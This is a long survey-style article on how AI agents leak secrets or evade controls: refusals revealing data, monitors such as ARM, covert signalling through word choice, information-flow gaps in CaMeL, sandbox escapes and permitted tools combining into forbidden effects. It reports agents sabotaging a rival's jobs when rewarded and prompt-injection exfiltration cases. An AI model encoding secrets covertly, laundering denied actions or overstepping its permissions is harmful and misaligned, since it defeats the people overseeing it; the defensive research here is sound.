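3. The assistant works out why. If *x*₁ or *x*₂ had been 9, the answer would have been 9 again. That would have exposed nobody, and the auditor would have given it. The refusal therefore means that both are below 9, so *x*₃ = 9.

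The auditor has revealed the information it tried to withhold. A single refusal can reveal even more. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the auditor reports that three numbers add up to 15 and then refuses to give their maximum. It would refuse only if all three were 5.

The problem is that the decision to refuse depends on the hidden data. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed auditors that decide using only what the asker already knows, namely the past queries, their answers and the new query. Such an auditor can refuse every query whose answer would be revealing under at least one set of values consistent with the past answers.

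After the first answer of 9, *x*₃ could be 9 and the other two lower. The auditor therefore refuses to answer max(*x*₁, *x*₂), whatever the actual bonuses are. The assistant could have predicted this, so it learns nothing from the refusal. "Simulatable" means that a program with no access to the data could reproduce every decision the auditor makes.

However, the auditor also refuses when the true answer is a harmless 9. Its guarantee covers only the decision to answer or refuse, so the answers still reveal what they contain. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a different auditor that also avoids leaks through refusals and can handle a mix of sums, maxima and minima.

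### When a refused call shapes the next one

An agent sees its refusals too. Suppose the supplier's hidden line tells the assistant to open a file called "dismissal – purchasing manager" in the HR folder. If the reply is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the assistant has learned that the file exists and can tell the supplier. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, names this pattern and defines it by four conditions:

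1. The monitor denies an action.
2. A later action has an observable effect, such as sending data to an outsider.
3. No tool result carries data from the denied action to the later one.
4. The later action would have been different if the agent hadn't attempted the first one or hadn't seen the denial.

The third condition explains why labels miss the leak. In a system such as FIDES, each tool result carries a label. A denied call returns no data to label, so the email appears unconnected to the HR folder. The denial influences the email through the model's reasoning, which the monitor can't see. Chinaei cites evidence that agents can infer the presence of a hidden monitor from blocked calls alone.

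Chinaei's own monitor, ARM, keeps a graph of the tool calls, their results and the fields in those results. It also records each denied call and draws a link, called a counterfactual edge, from the denial to the next call. Before allowing a call, ARM traces the call's history through the graph and blocks it if any of the data behind it came from an untrusted source or if a counterfactual edge leads to it.

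Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler monitor that checks whether the values in a call appear in the agent's history.

| Scenario | What the agent does | What ARM detects |
|---|---|---|
| Denied read | Fails to open /etc/shadow, a protected password file, then emails "shadow file exists" | The link from the denial to the email |
| Rewritten text | Reads an untrusted email about a $50,000 transfer, runs it through a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department | The untrusted email behind the formatted text |
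| Mixed record | Looks up a contact with a trusted name but an address from an untrusted source, then writes to that address | The separate trust level of the address field |

ARM blocked all three scenarios, and the simpler monitor allowed them all. Each check took less than a millisecond. However, Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simpler monitor lacked, and didn't run a larger benchmark with frontier models. Only the scenario with the denied read tests the new idea, because existing labels can already follow data through an intermediate tool.

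The denied read is also weaker evidence of a leak than it seems. ARM refused it before the request reached the file system, because the path matched a fixed list of protected patterns, so it would have refused whether or not the file existed. The agent learned only that the policy protects the path. By Kenthapadi and colleagues' standard, the refusal therefore revealed nothing about the file, and the email was a guess, though a good one, since Linux machines normally have that file. The scenario still meets Chinaei's four conditions because they require the denial to influence the later action, and a denial can do that without revealing a secret.

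ARM also blocks harmless calls. It can't detect whether a denial influenced the next call, so it treats that call as influenced. If the assistant tries the wrong folder, is denied access and then tries the right one, ARM blocks the second attempt too. That block is itself a denial, so the same rule would make the call after it suspect. A working system needs some way to end this chain. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the assistant by getting it to make a single forbidden call.

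Chinaei acknowledges the false alarms and suggests adjustable time windows as one refinement. The rule can also miss an agent that waits or transforms what it has learned over several steps. How often either error would occur in ordinary work is unknown, because the three scenarios contain no harmless tasks.

### What to tell the agent instead

A better-designed refusal can prevent some of these leaks. The runtime can check whether a path is within the assistant's permissions before it checks whether the file exists. It can then give the same reply, such as "not available to this assistant", for every path in the HR folder. The reply depends only on the path, which the assistant already knows.

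An agent becomes less useful if the runtime makes every error vague. If the assistant misspells the name of an order file, "file not found" lets it correct the mistake, but "not available" may lead it to request access it already has. In Kravchenko and colleagues' office tests, the agent finished far more tasks when blocked calls came with suggestions on how to proceed. The assistant is allowed to know which files are in the order folder, so errors there can be specific. Advice can also be specific if it doesn't depend on the secret. For example, "Ask HR" reveals nothing if the runtime returns it for every HR path. The runtime can record the full reason for each error in a log for the administrator.

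This works less well when the decision depends on a document's contents. Suppose the monitor restricts meeting notes to HR staff only if the notes mention a dismissal. If an assistant tries to forward notes it hasn't read and is refused, it can learn that they mention a dismissal. The company could restrict the whole folder instead, but then the assistant couldn't forward the harmless notes either.

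Limiting attempts slows an agent that tests many files or values. *Agents That Know Too Much* reports that attackers have reconstructed the hidden structure of databases by repeatedly querying a model that turns questions into database commands. ARM allows each tool at most 100 calls per session, which would stop a search through thousands of file names. But a salary fits into 17 bits, so an assistant that can ask whether the salary is above a given figure needs only 17 answers to determine it.

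*AuditLock* (2026) tests how well different query limits protect data by simulating an attacker who requests statistics on 400 records to reconstruct their hidden labels. The attacker recovered an average of 64% of the labels after 40 queries, 84% after 200, and all of them in every trial after 400. A tight limit therefore prevented a complete reconstruction but still allowed a partial one. The limit also has to apply to everyone who might share answers, including other agents.

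Some databases give false information rather than refuse a request. *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a lecture from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, explains why. Suppose a user without clearance tries to add a record for Ann when a secret record for her already exists. Rejecting the new record would reveal that something about Ann is secret. The database can instead keep both versions and show each user the one that matches their clearance, which is called polyinstantiation. The version for users without clearance may be a cover story, a false value that hides the existence of the real one, because even an entry marked "not released" would reveal that something is being withheld.

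In *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, Sandhu and Jajodia have the database create a cover story only when a user explicitly requests one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Inference and Cover Stories* warns that nearly every cover story contains some true information, which must not help reveal the secret. Sandhu and Jajodia's *Eliminating Polyinstantiation Securely* (1992) argues that an honest database can keep secrets by using a restricted form of polyinstantiation, without sacrificing the integrity of the data or the availability of the service.

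A false value can do more harm than a refusal because the agent acts on it. If the staff calendar conceals the purchasing manager's dismissal in May by showing the manager as available in June, the assistant may book a supplier to travel to a June meeting. It may also save the false availability in its notes, and an employee who later relies on those notes will have no reason to doubt it.

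## Can a secret leak out through answers that look harmless?

An agent that needs a true value can't do its job if that value is hidden or replaced with a cover story. A payroll assistant has to read the salaries, so the company has to keep it from revealing them through anything it writes or does. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty for ordinary programs. A customer gives confidential data to a service and wants to stop the service from passing it to the service's owner. Unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

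Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel that carries them:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels carry information out openly. The service's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, for example, and the amount can encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed.

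For the payroll assistant, the equivalents are its saved notes, its emails, and the length or timing of those emails. Many writers now use "covert channel" for a deliberate signal and "side channel" for an unintended one.

Lampson proposes masking legitimate and covert channels, which means letting the customer determine what goes into them. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices. For covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the service down or add pointless disk reads so that its activity matches the customer's specification. Because this can take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggests a less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

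### Reading a secret number from ordinary answers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret can affect a model's answers by accident. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. Then they made ordinary requests, such as asking for 20 random numbers of the same length as the secret. They also asked for the secret directly 160 times, in ways that ranged from a plain question to a demand to ignore all previous instructions, and the models refused every time.

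The attack used only text that any customer of the model could see. For each model, the researchers made up secrets, collected the model's answers and trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from those answers. They tested the decoder on answers it hadn't seen. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did hardly better than guessing.

| Length of secret | Best results | Guessing |
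|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Every secret recovered from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Every secret recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of secrets recovered from Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

These are the best results over many requests and several decoders. There are only 100 two-digit secrets, and all the test values were in the decoder's training data. The 82% is stronger evidence because the researchers kept those test numbers out of the training data, but it required an attacker who chose each request based on the digits already recovered. With fixed requests, the rate for Opus was 44%. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked little about two-digit secrets and almost nothing about longer ones.

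The attack depends on two main conditions. The attacker must know how long the secret is, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The model's instructions must also single out the secret as something to protect, since general advice to be discreet gives the model no particular value to avoid. A PIN in an assistant's instructions could easily meet both, while a salary in a long spreadsheet may meet neither.

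The attacker can train the decoder on the public version of a model and then use it against any company that runs that model. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of collecting the answers at about $7 for two-digit secrets in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and about $5,000 for four-digit secrets in Opus. They also tested an active version, in which the attacker sends messages to make an agent leak a Social Security number through innocent-looking text, and it often worked.

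### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model gives a number away by avoiding it. Suppose a model picks evenly among the numbers from 00 to 99 but never picks the secret one. After *n* picks, chance alone leaves out an average of

99 × (98/99)^*n*

of the other numbers. That is about 13 after 200 picks, so the secret is still hard to find among the gaps. After 1,000 picks it is about 0.004, and the only missing number is almost certainly the secret.

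Real models don't pick evenly, and most don't avoid the secret completely. The researchers therefore measure suppression as

1 − *P*(secret) / 10^(−*N*),

where *P*(secret) is the share of the model's *N*-digit numbers that match the secret. The score is 1 if the secret never appears and 0 if it appears as often as chance would predict.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more (rank correlation 0.95). The correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret slightly more than Opus did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less. A better test was to put several numbers of the same length in the context and tell the model to protect one. For most of the leaky models, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but it never recovered the other numbers.

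The wording of the instruction also mattered. The decoder recovered 64% of Opus's digits when the instruction was a long, formal policy, but only 5%, less than guessing would, when it was "Keep it private". The researchers had trained the decoder on answers given under a third instruction, so a decoder trained on answers given under the short one might have recovered more. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five instructions tested.

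If avoidance is the cause, models that follow instructions more strictly should leak more, and most of the more capable models did. They also produced less varied numbers, which leaves less randomness to hide a distortion. But the link between capability and variety is no longer statistically significant if either of two models is left out, and the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also leaked heavily. Tracking one model through its training gives cleaner evidence. For OLMo-3-32B-Think, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits after the final stage.

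A model's writing can also hint at a secret it was told to keep. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without hinting at it. They then tested whether a model could match the word to the correct story when given two. For Opus 4.6, the match was correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the word never appeared in the story. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

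When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every association with the secret word, most steered their stories away from it. Accuracy for Opus fell to 25%, so reversing every guess would have been right 75% of the time. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set its story in a lighthouse for 10 or 11 of the 15 secret words, but not when the word was "lighthouse".

### How many signals does a secret need?

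An assistant could leak a nine-digit number in thirty emails by opening each with either "Hi" or "Hello", and no single email would look suspicious. Thirty two-way choices have 2³⁰ combinations, slightly more than the billion possible values of a nine-digit number.

Errors slow such a channel down without closing it, as Lampson pointed out. If each signal is wrong with probability *p*, it carries at most

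1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

At *p* = 0.1 that is about 0.53 bits, so the same number needs at least 57 signals instead of 30.

Accidental leaks add up in the same way. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Anyone can download this model's weights, so an attacker can calculate how likely it was to write a given list under each possible PIN. The best guess is the PIN *s* with the highest total

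ℓ(*y*₁; *s*) + ℓ(*y*₂; *s*) + … + ℓ(*y*ₙ; *s*),

where ℓ(*y*; *s*) is the average log-probability of each piece of list *y* if the PIN were *s*.

The researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 remaining lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 of the 50 were among their top five guesses. A four-digit PIN holds 13.3 bits, so where the attack succeeded, each list supplied roughly two-thirds of a bit on average. In smaller tests on two other open models, the attack recovered one of six PINs from one model and none of six from the other.

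### How a bit escapes data tracking

Information-flow labels can stop many of these leaks, because a system such as FIDES treats everything a model writes after reading a secret as secret too. The tracking has to cover every path, though. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a gap in CaMeL. Their example uses a bank balance, but the same trick works with a planned dismissal:

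1. Set *a* and *b* to "yes".
2. If a dismissal is planned, set *a* to "no".
3. If *a* is "yes", set *b* to "no".
4. If *b* is "yes", email the supplier.

| | Dismissal planned | No dismissal planned |
|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | *a* is "no", labelled secret | *a* is "yes", labelled public |
| After step 3 | *b* is "yes", labelled public | *b* is "no", labelled public |
| Step 4 | The email goes out | No email |

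CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that the program takes. If a dismissal is planned, the program skips the change in step 3, so *b* keeps its public label. The supplier can then learn about the dismissal from the fact that the email arrives, whatever it contains.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, that closes this gap. It stops a program when a secret condition would change something public, which in this example happens at step 2. Stopping also reveals one bit, because the program stops only if a dismissal is planned. Most such systems accept a leak of one bit per run. But CaMeL runs its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that carries no labels, so an attacker who can trigger retries could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the tracked program, so secret labels carry over to the next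 attempt.

The researchers also proved a limit on what remains, and a computer checked the proof. Take two worlds that differ only in the secret. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome *q* in each, and let *d* and *e* be the probabilities that the program never finishes. Then

½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ (*d* + *e*)/2.

If the program always finishes, the observer sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both worlds. If it fails to finish 2% of the time in one world and 4% in the other, the differences in probability across all outcomes add up to at most six percentage points. The theorem covers final results, not how long a run takes.

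An agent with this protection can still be useful. On 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, an LLMbda agent completed 36, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on, although the LLMbda agent enforced only some of those policies.

Repetition can leak more than one bit in a single run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so the website's access log reveals the number. The paper's suggested remedies include capping the number of repetitions and combining the fetches into one request.

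### Giving the model a handle instead of the secret

The surest remedy is to keep the secret out of the model's context and let the agent use it through an opaque handle, a meaningless reference that a trusted program can exchange for the real value. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a gateway stores an invoice and gives the model a random-looking reference with a short summary. When the model outputs a request to send the invoice, a policy program checks that exact request, and another trusted program then retrieves the invoice and sends it. The reference doesn't depend on the invoice's contents, so on its own it carries no information about them.

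Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on 496 attacks that tried to extract private data through final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. With GPT-4o mini, data leaked in 94% of cases without a defence and in 3.2% with SecureClaw. On a sample of 24 attacks, removing only the handles raised the number of leaks through messages between agents from zero to five. In the full test, 15 of the 16 remaining leaks were in final answers. The summaries deliberately release some information, and the model can repeat it.

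Handles work especially well for passwords and keys because a model rarely needs to read them. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe a broker that uses a credential on the agent's behalf, so the agent can request a narrow set of actions but can't copy the key. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes working software in which tools fetch secrets only when they run and mask them in the results. A mask that looks for the exact value could still miss an encoded copy.

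A badly designed placeholder can prevent the agent from doing its job. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) replaced file paths and credentials with placeholders in 200 tasks. With generic placeholders, all four models completed only 2.5% of the tasks. With placeholders that kept details such as a file's folder and type, they completed between 89.5% and 100%. But those details also reveal information, since a PDF's location in a folder called "legal" suggests something about its contents.

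The system also has to recognise what to protect. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when only the prompt stated the rule, and in none when a program enforced it on tool calls. But the model received sensitive values in all seven cases where they appeared outside the named fields.

### Fixed formats, query limits and noise

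Some tasks require the model to read the secret. For example, an assistant that explains to employees why their pay has changed needs the pay figures. The company can then restrict what the assistant sends to outsiders, which is close to Lampson's masking. If the assistant can only choose among *n* set replies, each choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits, as with the fixed labels in Willison's dual-LLM design. The timing of a reply can carry more unless the runtime fixes that too.

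Experiments support using answer formats that leave the model little choice. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers between 1 and 10, Qwen wrote nearly identical lists whatever the PIN, and their method did no better than guessing. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. To produce random numbers, the assistant could call a random-number generator that has no access to the secret.

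Query limits reduce the number of signals an attacker can collect. In a preliminary test on 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none exactly from three or fewer lists, but recovered half from 20 lists. But a limit doesn't prevent an attacker from practising on the public model, and if only a few secrets are plausible, one answer may be enough. When the possibilities were four PINs or no PIN, a single list was enough to identify the right one 77% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

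Noise is less well tested. When Bhardwaj and colleagues randomly disturbed the scores Qwen uses to choose digits, the number of PINs recovered fell from four out of six to one, and then to none with more noise. But the noisy runs used a lower-precision version of the model, so the noise may not explain the whole drop. The noise also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### What refusals and text filters can do

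Text filters catch secrets that a model copies outright, which happens often enough to matter. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Qwen for made-up software identifiers, about 56% of the outputs contained the PIN. But for the lists of even numbers, removing copies and near-copies only lowered the single-list success rate from 77% to above 73%. A filter that removed every number wouldn't be enough either. Fairoze and colleagues tested one-digit secrets with real users' requests. After they deleted all digits from Opus's answers, a decoder still recovered the secret 61% of the time.

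Stricter instructions don't reliably reduce leakage. Warning Qwen that someone would audit its output for leaks lowered the single-list success rate from 79% to 44%, still more than twice the rate for guessing. Opus leaked most under the most forceful policy. A company can't tell from a model's refusals whether an instruction has reduced leakage or increased it, because a model can refuse every direct question and still leak.

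The danger for everyday email is less certain. Most of the evidence comes from tests where the secret was a short random number and the request let the model choose more numbers. Fairoze and colleagues detected no leakage of two-digit secrets when they asked for things like recipes or trivia quizzes. They also trained a classifier to detect whether Opus had a particular personal memory in its context when it wrote routine messages. The classifier detected about 64% of the memories that were present but raised a false alarm for about 32% of those that were absent, and the test covered only one person's profile. One message therefore gives an attacker only weak evidence, but an attacker may be able to collect many.

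A filter on the payroll assistant's outgoing mail can therefore catch a copied salary, and the assistant can refuse someone who asks for one. Neither safeguard can guarantee that the salaries it has read don't influence its other messages. For a password, the company can avoid the problem by giving the assistant a handle instead of the password itself. For salaries that the assistant has to read, the company can limit how freely it writes to outsiders afterwards, or have an agent that has never seen the salaries write those messages.

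## How does a forbidden result come about through permitted actions?

Suppose a company stops its assistant's send-email tool from attaching files to outside mail. An assistant that has read the salary list may still be able to pass it to a supplier by attaching it to a calendar invitation or saving it in a folder the supplier can open. A monitor whose rule covers only the email tool allows both. This is policy evasion, in which an agent reaches a forbidden result through actions that each pass the policy, whether or not anyone intends it.

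The rule covers named actions, but the company cares about their effects. Let *P* be the set of tool calls that the policy permits and *F* the set of outcomes the company wants to prevent. A monitor that checks calls one at a time ensures that every call is in *P*. The company needs a stronger guarantee, that no sequence of calls from *P* leads to an outcome in *F*.

### Another tool with the same effect

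In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Yoshiaki Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools during one session and sort them into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. The agent listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 had to be loaded by running a search. The first 43 covered all ten classes, so an administrator who inspected the list at the start would have missed 70% of the tools but no class of effect.

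If an administrator removed every tool except the shell, the agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in its environment. It would lose the other five effects in the inventory, which included publishing and contacting a person, because they required credentials that the shell didn't have. Removing only the shell would have stopped the agent from reading secrets, but other tools could produce the rest of the effects. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and the inventory doesn't account for permission prompts that might stop a particular call.

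*AuthorityLens* found the same gap in finished products. It checked whether three coding agents, in 13 configurations, could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. One agent, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that blocks the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the shell. Plan mode could produce the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

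Locking a resource works better than removing some of the tools that can reach it. In *Beyond Guardrails*, Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa planted an instruction in a project's README file that told an agent to read a random value from a protected file and send it to a test server. The agent obtained the value in six of ten runs with all its tools, and in six of ten after the researchers removed several. When they changed the file's permissions so that the agent's account couldn't read it, the agent tried in eight of ten runs and never succeeded. They tested only one small model, with ten runs per setting, so the exact rates mean little.

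### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can sometimes produce a forbidden result by combining tools, none of which could produce it alone. For example, it can read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outsider, passing a separate permission check at each step. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this permission laundering.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives a precise way to describe such combinations. Start with a set *A* of things the agent can do, and a list of rules of the form "if the agent has everything in *S*, it also gets everything in *T*". The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and everything the rules add to it. The agent is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. The office assistant needs only one rule:

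{can read salaries, can write to the supplier} → {can give salaries to the supplier}.

An agent that can only read salaries is safe, and so is one that can only write to the supplier, but an agent that can do both is not. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. A company that has vetted each tool separately therefore hasn't shown that the tools are safe together. There are also many combinations to check. Ten tools form 90 ordered pairs and 143 tools form 20,306, not counting longer sequences.

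A monitor can catch many of these sequences if it tracks the data. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a database tool and a tool for managing projects on GitHub, each acceptable alone. Its policy blocks the agent from using the GitHub tool after the database tool when doing so would send records to the outside service.

ChainCaps labels each value with the places it may go and combines the labels much as FIDES does, so a summary can go only where the document it came from may go. On 82 tasks with five frontier models, ChainCaps cut the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps covers only the data movements it can observe, and it depends on accurate tool descriptions.

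As with secrecy, some violations don't show up in any single run. For example, a company may let its assistant use an employee's medical note to arrange sick leave but not to recommend a bonus. If the assistant reads the note and recommends a low bonus, only a comparison with another run could show whether the note influenced the amount. Pandey (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, proves that a monitor that checks each action separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect these violations. None of the six guardrail systems Pandey surveyed compares runs.

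### An approved address with more behind it

Companies often control an agent's network traffic with an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker, the allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. That address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account, and the access key in the request determines which account receives them. The request used the attacker's key, so the files went to the attacker's account.

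Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a capability grant, because approving an address gives the agent every function there. The office assistant would have the same problem if its employer approved the address of a cloud storage provider that keeps all its customers' files there.

Anthropic couldn't remove its own address, so it added a proxy that inspects the requests sent there. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by other customers' programs.

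### Files that a trusted program acts on later

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets the agent write inside the project folder and protects the rest of the computer. But programs outside the sandbox also read that folder. Code editors, for instance, load a project's settings, and some settings specify commands for the editor to run. An agent can therefore write a permitted file that has no effect until a trusted program acts on it with permissions the agent lacks.

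Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe escapes from the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe. They conclude that an agent's reach includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Their employer, Pillar Security, sells protection against this problem, but the vendors' responses support the findings. The makers of Cursor and Codex fixed the faults reported to them. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity but gave them a lower rating because it considered the faults hard to exploit.

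A trusted program may act before the user has agreed to anything. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's command in the settings could run before the user answered. Anthropic changed the order after outside researchers reported the problem.

Delayed effects can occur in an office too. Suppose the assistant is allowed to save files in a folder called "outgoing", and an older program emails everything in that folder to suppliers each night. If the assistant saves the salary list there, the program will email it to suppliers that night. The check on the assistant's send-email tool never runs, because the assistant never calls that tool.

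An agent can also affect its own later sessions. In Takashita's inventory, 66 of the 143 tools had effects that would outlast a reset of the agent's context, such as a change to the repository or a task scheduled for later. These lasting effects fell into six classes, and cutting off the network tools would not have removed any of those classes.

### Attackers, eager models and accidents

An attacker looks for gaps in a policy and can try again after a failure. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites the case of Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. The project had an agent whose only job was to sort incoming reports, but the agent shared credentials with the system that published new versions. An attacker took over the agent through prompt injection, which led to the publication of an unauthorised package.

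A model that strongly pursues a goal finds a way around a rule because the rule blocks that goal. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated financial system with fixed limits. Some agents developed multi-step strategies to get past the limits without being told to.

Kanchi examined what leads a model to do this. Two agents running the same model each had to finish a software release on shared machines. The system let either agent cancel the other's jobs, but each agent's written assignment covered only its own jobs, and nobody told them to interfere. In the runs below, an agent's score depended on doing better than the other. Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain. Each figure is the number of runs out of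 52 in which an agent interfered.

| Interfering with the other release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed with the gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool for interfering in every run, so their permissions stayed the same while the information they saw varied. When each agent's score depended only on its own release, interference was rare even when the gain was listed. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this setting and another, although Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness, and less often about whose job it was.

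Evasion can also happen by accident. A colleague might open a shared folder to every supplier, and the assistant, which has no information about the change, might then save an order file there. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats this as the basic threat, in which authorised calls combine to give more access than any single policy was meant to allow, with no adversary involved.

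These differences affect which defences work. A monitor that traces untrusted instructions can catch an injected attack, but when the cause is an eager model or an accident, there may be no untrusted text to trace. Telling an agent which alternatives are permitted may be enough for an eager model but won't deter an attacker. If the assistant's account can't open the salary list, the list is protected in all three cases.

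### Can a program find every route in advance?

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no program can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden result. This is true even when the only forbidden result is that someone gains a particular right. A company may therefore not be able to use a program to check whether its agent's permissions allow a forbidden result.

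They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. An example is "if Sam owns the file, give Joe the right to read it". A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't have it before. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can make that right leak.

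The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape:

1. Each program in the table represents one square of the tape and owns the program for the next square.
2. A program's rights to itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is currently reading that square, the machine's state.
3. Each step of the machine corresponds to one command, which changes these rights and creates a new program when the machine needs more tape.
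4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every table whether a right will leak.

An algorithm can answer the question for some restricted systems. One such restriction is that each command performs only one operation, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected Harrison and colleagues' proof of how hard this case is. The question can also be answered if no command can create anything, because the table then has only finitely many possible states, but checking them may take impractically long. Other restrictions make the check fast. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, points to a system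 that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, which can be checked in time proportional to its size.

Harrison and colleagues said that their result shouldn't discourage people from verifying particular systems. The closure is easy to compute for an agent with a fixed list of possible capabilities and rules that only add to the ones it has. A program applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. It must stop eventually because the list is finite and every round before the last adds at least one item from it. Making sure that the list and the rules are complete is harder.

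Trusted programs make this especially difficult. Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving out anyone who could pass on the right but can be relied on not to, so that their test gives a useful answer. The code editors that Cohen and colleagues studied would have seemed reliable, yet they ran what the agent had written.

An analysis of permissions can also be too pessimistic. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object that such analyses consider only how access rights are arranged, though a program that holds a right can restrict how others use it. For example, a table of permissions might show that Cowork can reach Anthropic's service but not that the proxy rejects an attacker's key.

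### Writing policies about effects

Takashita built a checker that computes reach for a trading application with an AI component. The developer declares which dangerous functions each entry point may use, and the checker follows the calls in the source code to find which ones it can reach. Takashita planted eight faults, and the checker caught all of them. The application's earlier test, which searched one file for forbidden words, caught two. One of those words, "place_order", appeared nowhere in the code, and the functions that did place orders weren't on the list.

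On a second application, the checker initially found only three of the 11 entry points that could reach a dangerous function, because that application used programming features absent from the first. Takashita fixed the checker to find the rest, but also wrote both applications and planted the faults, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

Tools can also be labeled with their effects. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each of an office assistant's 18 tools is labeled with the kind of effect it has, the resources it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call would change anything further. A policy about effects can then apply to new tools without being rewritten. For example, if the email and calendar tools are both labeled as sending data outside the company, one rule covers both.

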